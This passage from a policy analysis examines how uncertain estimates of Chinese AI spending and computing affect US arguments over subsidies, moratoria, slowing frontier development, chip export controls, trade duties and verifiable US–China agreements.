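| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 4.9 | 140 |
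| GPT-5 | United States | 66 | 150 |
| Grok 4 | United States | 500 | 147 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored within three points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the computing. With chips running at 40% of full speed, Dean's figure, a run of that size would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a month, or about 0.2% of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted in China. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous margin to change the conclusion that Kimi K2 Thinking used far less computing.

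These figures leave out experiments and failed runs, which can cost far more. Early reports put DeepSeek's training budget at $6 million, but the AI Futures Project cites a later estimate of the real cost that is closer to $1.6 billion, much of it presumably for chips bought before export controls tightened. Even the larger sum is 2.5% of the roughly $64 billion that Chinese companies reported in AI capex for 2025, so hidden state money isn't needed to explain it.

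Scarcity may have encouraged this efficiency. BOFIT describes Chinese developers who accept somewhat lower accuracy to make their models faster and cheaper to run. Methods also spread quickly between countries through published papers and researchers who change jobs, so a laboratory with fewer chips can use ideas that others spent money developing.

Chinese laboratories also train models on the answers of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers, and cites a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation let them avoid building their own data pipelines. Anthropic is a party to this dispute, but OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. If the practice is widespread, some of the computing costs behind Chinese models appear in American companies' financial accounts.

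The benchmark can also make the gap look smaller than it is. The 2.7% appears to be a difference in ratings on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Suppose the best American model has a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese one 1,460, which is 2.7% lower. On the chess-style scale that such sites use, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models. Forecasters therefore cannot use the percentage to estimate the difference in money or computing between the two models.

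Benchmarks also cover only models that outsiders can test. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, made this point in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Chinese developers have released many of their best models, while American companies keep their strongest ones private, and Tang thinks the real gap may be widening. If so, there is less of a mismatch between spending and results to explain.

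## How the uncertainty affects strategic arguments

Companies, politicians and campaigners use comparisons of AI spending to argue for very different policies. Estimates of Chinese AI investment for 2026 range from $90 billion to $225 billion, which implies that the United States invests between 2.7 and 8.9 times as much. This uncertainty weakens an argument only if its conclusion would change within that range, and several of the best-known arguments don't depend mainly on the size of the American lead.

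### Matching Chinese state money

In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House science office that America was competing with a Chinese Communist Party determined to lead the world by 2030. It described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and asked for relief from "overly burdensome state laws", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked for tax credits for AI servers and data centres, and for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing (Lehane, 2025).

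The best argument for matching China's state financing is that a state can keep funding unprofitable companies long after private investors would give up. If Beijing is doing this on a scale nobody has recorded, American companies could lose to rivals that never need to make a profit.

Even under the high estimate, American companies would still be spending at least 2.7 times as much as China, so the estimate does not support matching China dollar for dollar. The $70 billion gap between the middle and high estimates is only 9–12% of American spending. OpenAI's main example, DeepSeek, is also disputed. The Internet Governance Project (2025) says the company is not state-subsidised and accuses OpenAI of making false statements to exaggerate the threat. China's national AI fund has since bought a stake in DeepSeek of only about 0.28%.

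For government research, the uncertainty is large enough to change the policy conclusion. ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reports that more than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI for science, and that Republican lawmakers called it essential to staying ahead of China. Estimates of Chinese government spending on AI research run from $2 billion to $16 billion a year. If the $5 billion were all for one year, matching China would require no new money at the low estimate and roughly triple the funding at the high one.

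Federal research has a better justification that does not depend on how much China spends. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that society often gains far more from early-stage AI research than any company can earn from it, so companies do too little of it. That would be a reason to fund work on cybersecurity or on how AI models work internally.

Lehane's requests rest largely on electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States added 51. Chan (2026) puts the Chinese addition in 2025 at over 540 gigawatts, and recommends faster permits for American power projects and more computing for university researchers. Hidden AI funding does not affect these figures, but they exaggerate China's advantage. About 80% of the 2025 capacity was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, and data centres will use only some of the new capacity.

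### Looser rules

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Whether he is right depends mostly on how strict the rules are.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that currently proposed AI safety rules, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, would add 1–2% to the cost of training. This would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing to about 9.8-fold.

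The formula for China's lag does not include Chinese spending, so the result is the same at any level of that spending. If rules raise the cost of computing by a fraction c, the United States loses ln(1 + c) ÷ ln g years of its lead, where g is the factor by which computing grows each year. At g = 2.5, a 2% cost increase loses about eight days. Alexander allows that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and a 10% increase would lose about five weeks. The rules could still matter in other ways, for example by delaying releases or discouraging hospitals and schools from using AI. Alexander thinks rules on such users are a bigger danger to the American lead.

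If China's lag came only from computing, it would be about 2.4 years in the low spending case and 1.1 years in the high one, so a one-year American moratorium would use up less than half of the lead in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. But Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, so a year's halt by the United States alone could erase the lead in either case. Johnson's argument therefore holds against a long unilateral moratorium, whatever China spends, but not against the kind of rules Alexander describes.

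### Slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Parrack takes the safety case as given and asks whether the United States has enough of a lead to slow down. He would limit the computing that laboratories use for research while they go on selling AI services, and he argues that the lead is large enough for this because the American advantage in computing is 9 to 1.

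Parrack makes two calculations from that ratio. If China put half its computing into AI research and an American laboratory matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing left for everything else as China would. He also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5. The table repeats both calculations for smaller leads, assuming that the laboratories' advantage shrinks in proportion.

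| American lead in computing | Computing left for other uses, relative to China | Research speed of a leading US laboratory, relative to a Chinese one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 17 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 to 1 | 11 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 to 1 | 7 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.7 to 1 | 4.4 times | 1.0 times |

If smuggling were at the top of Epoch AI's range, the US lead that Parrack estimates would fall to about 6 to 1. The last row uses the smallest spending ratio, which understates the US lead in computing because a dollar buys less computing in China. The United States could still deploy far more AI than China in every row, but it would lose the faster research that is supposed to let it recover if slowing down goes wrong.

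Parrack's argument depends more on how China uses its chips than on how many it has. He lists as an objection that China could pool its computing. If it pooled half, the project would have about 5% of the world's computing, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10–15% at the end of 2025. Matching the project would then have taken a third to a half of OpenAI's computing, more than the "small fraction" Parrack has in mind. OpenAI has grown quickly since, so the share should now be smaller. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would centralise almost all of its computing and the United States hardly any, and noted that the American lead widens if either assumption is relaxed.

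Two of Parrack's other points do not depend on spending. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace may lose little time. A lead also helps little if China can steal the models, so time to improve security is valuable even against a poorly funded rival.

### Limits on chips and investment

Anthropic wants tighter limits on chips. It calls computing the most important ingredient of the best models, and Chhabra (2025) testified for the company that access to advanced chips was the one point he wanted senators to remember.

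Hidden Chinese money strengthens this argument, because the controls matter most when China has cash that it cannot turn into chips. After paying to install Huawei's whole expected output for 2026, China would have about $20 billion left in the low case and $155 billion in the high case. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy 800,000 in the low case and 6.2 million in the high case, the latter being more than three times the number ChinaTalk counted inside China. These are upper limits, since some of the money goes to buildings, salaries and other chips.

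Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that support the same conclusion. In these projections, the United States would add 31 times as much computing as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large direct sales to China. The last case assumes that Chinese companies could pay for the chips, so it is less likely if the low spending estimates are right.

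In the longer term, state money works against the export controls. Chan argues that the controls have slowed China in the near term but have also pushed it to build its own chip industry. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90% before 2023. Part of that rise comes from Nvidia being kept out, so it does not show that Chinese chips have become competitive. But if the state is spending more on chip factories than anyone has counted, the controls will probably lose their effect sooner.

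Limits on American investment in China look less effective. According to Leia Wang's ChinaTalk article, foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023. Dollar funds supplied nearly 14% of the money Chinese venture firms raised in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025. An American ban on venture investment would therefore remove little money, however much the Chinese state is adding. But large companies still use foreign finance. ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan, which two American banks coordinated, was more than twice the private AI investment Quid recorded in China for 2025. Restricting loans of that kind would matter more, especially if the state has little hidden money to replace them.

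### Trade barriers

The most direct influence of subsidy estimates is on trade policy. Boullenois and colleagues, in a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, warn that Chinese gains in market share could threaten up to $650 billion of G7 exports by 2030, about 12% of the G7's manufacturing exports. They want governments to coordinate their trade defences and industrial policies. Li argues that the objection to the OECD's interest-rate benchmark also applies to its finding that subsidies explain almost 60% of Chinese firms' gains in market share, because the model behind that finding uses the OECD's estimates of cheap loans.

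The benchmark can determine whether a duty is legal. Under the WTO's subsidy agreement, investigators must normally drop a case if the subsidy is below 1% of the product's value, or 2% for developing countries. The OECD's average for large Chinese manufacturers, 2.4% of revenue, exceeds both limits. The lower figures calculated earlier from Li's objection were 1.6%, which exceeds only the 1% limit, and 0.9%, which is below both. Actual cases use figures for particular companies and products, and the OECD says its results do not prejudge them.

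The projection of lost exports is less sensitive to this uncertainty because it extends the recent growth in China's market share and needs no estimate of subsidies. The projection would justify protecting an industry for security reasons, but it would not show that China had competed unfairly.

Neither argument has much to do with AI models, since duties apply to goods. Wang suggests that governments limit Chinese AI companies' access to foreign customers instead. This might matter because four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese in April 2026, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. But many Chinese models are free to download, and customs controls cannot stop downloads.

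Most of these arguments assume that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will win everything. The same Asia Society article disputes this, pointing out that the most popular model on the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticises the idea of a zero-sum race. If they are right, a better estimate of Chinese spending would settle much less than either side expects.

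### The cost of each error

A government has to choose a policy before it knows which estimate is right. Suppose it can race or slow down, and its rival's hidden spending is either low or high. The numbers below are invented scores for how bad each outcome is, with 100 the worst.

| | Rival's spending is low | Rival's spending is high |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 | 30 |
| Slow down | 0 | 100 |

Racing brings a loss of 30, in money and accidents, whatever the rival does, so a country that races because it overestimated the rival's spending wastes 30. If it underestimates that spending and slows down, it loses 100. If p is the probability that the rival's spending is high, slowing down has an expected loss of 100p, and racing is better when p is above 30%. A new report of secret Chinese funds that raised p from 20% to 40% would change the decision from slowing down to racing.

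If the government thinks racing could lead to losing control of AI, it might put the harm from racing at 80. It should then race only if p is above 80%, so the same report would not change its decision. Parrack's argument instead lowers the harm from underestimating China. If a large reserve of computing lets the United States catch up after a mistake, that harm might be 40 instead of 100. With the harm from racing at its original value of 30, the threshold rises from 30% to 75%.

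Amodei and Johnson could agree on every spending figure and still disagree about policy. A high estimate of a rival's spending is cautious only if racing has few downsides, though many people treat it as cautious regardless.

The table also treats the rival's spending as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. Suppose two countries each spend 100 and want only to match each other, but each overestimates the other's spending by 20%. Both raise their spending to 120. Each then estimates the other's spending at 144 and matches that. After five rounds, both are spending about 250.

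Estimation errors can cause a spending race even when the countries do not want to spend equal amounts. If the United States wants to spend twice as much as China, and China wants to spend half as much as the United States, their aims are compatible and spending can stay where it is. With the same 20% error on each side, spending starts to climb. If the United States wants to spend three times as much and China still wants to spend half, spending climbs even when both estimates are perfect, so better estimates can stop a race only if errors are causing it.

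This example fits government programmes better than company spending, because American technology companies compete mainly with one another. Governments can also misread each other's intentions, not just their spending. Qi, writing in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who see the American debate over slowing down as a shared effort to contain China. An American slowdown might not reassure Beijing unless China could observe it.

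### Who makes the estimates

The people who produce spending figures often benefit from a high or a low estimate. Governments have reasons both to overstate and to understate their spending. China announces the target size of its funds at home, where a large programme impresses investors and local officials, but reports few of its subsidies to the WTO, where a large programme could lead to duties.

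Companies also have interests in this debate. OpenAI asked for public support while describing the Chinese threat, and Anthropic competes with the developers it wants to deprive of chips. Nvidia wants to sell to China, so it gains if Washington believes that the export controls do not work. Alexander, who supports the AI safety movement, has an interest in finding that safety rules cost little.

An American business lobby and the State Department paid for the studies by Boullenois and colleagues and by CSIS, while Li, Zhu and Guo work for Chinese institutions with ties to the government. The American-funded estimates are higher, as one would expect given that research institutes depend on their funders.

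A biased source can still use a sound method. Anyone with the listed companies' accounts can repeat Li's benchmark test, and the calculation doesn't depend on who employs Li. The OECD's benchmark counts risk twice, which is a problem regardless of who found it.

The motives behind an estimate matter more when readers cannot check it. Nobody outside the OECD can recalculate its company-level figures, and General Jamieson never published the method behind the $70 billion claim. Bias can also affect which estimates exist, since a trade association has little reason to commission a study that would find small subsidies. Knowing who paid for an estimate is therefore most useful for deciding which assumptions to check first, such as the benchmark, the currency conversion and the definition of AI.

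### Spending or computing as the basis of an agreement

If the United States and China decided to slow down, they would need something to limit, but they are a long way from that decision. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes an agreement to talk, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the same September summit while Trump resisted curbs. In June remarks posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. Noahpinion, an economics blog, also argues that China is more likely to cooperate if the American lead is comfortable. Neither gives a figure for the lead required.

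A limit on AI spending would be hard to define and easy to evade. The two countries would have to agree on whether to count a cheap loan in full, which exchange rate to use and how much of a chip factory's cost to attribute to AI. Each would also have to check the other's spending using accounts the other keeps. Even after the Soviet archives began to open, historians could not settle how much Moscow had spent on defence.

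CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that computing power should be the main measure of the AI competition. It estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (specialised AI chips) and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Epoch AI estimates that the ratio in computing power is roughly 7 to 1, because American chips are faster. A treaty that capped the number of chips would favour the country with the better ones, so negotiators would have to agree on a unit of measurement.

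| What the agreement limits | What inspectors could check | How a country could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Budgets and company accounts | Use state banks, funds or cheap power |
| Number of chips | Factory output, customs records, data centres | Make each chip faster |
| Total computing power | The same, plus the chips' specifications | Hide chips or rent them abroad |
| Computing used to develop new models | Activity inside the data centres | Disguise training as ordinary use |

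Remote estimates of computing power are no more precise than estimates of spending. The high end of the 2026 spending range is 2.5 times the low end. The ratio is 2.7 in ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China can use, and almost four for the single data centre at Horinger. An agreement that allowed each side to grow by 20% a year could not rely on estimates this imprecise.

Inspectors could narrow the range of computing estimates by counting the chips in a building and comparing the total with factory and customs records. Governments could also require chips to report their location, which Alexander says safety advocates already want. No similar inspection would reveal how much of a state bank's loan was a subsidy.

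The slowdown Parrack proposes would be the hardest to check, because it limits what laboratories do with their chips. A data centre that trains a new model can look the same from a satellite as one that answers customers' questions. Telling them apart would require access to the machines, which each government would probably regard as a risk to its companies' secrets. A limit on total computing would be easier to verify, but it would restrict ordinary uses of AI and become less effective over time as better methods got more out of each chip.
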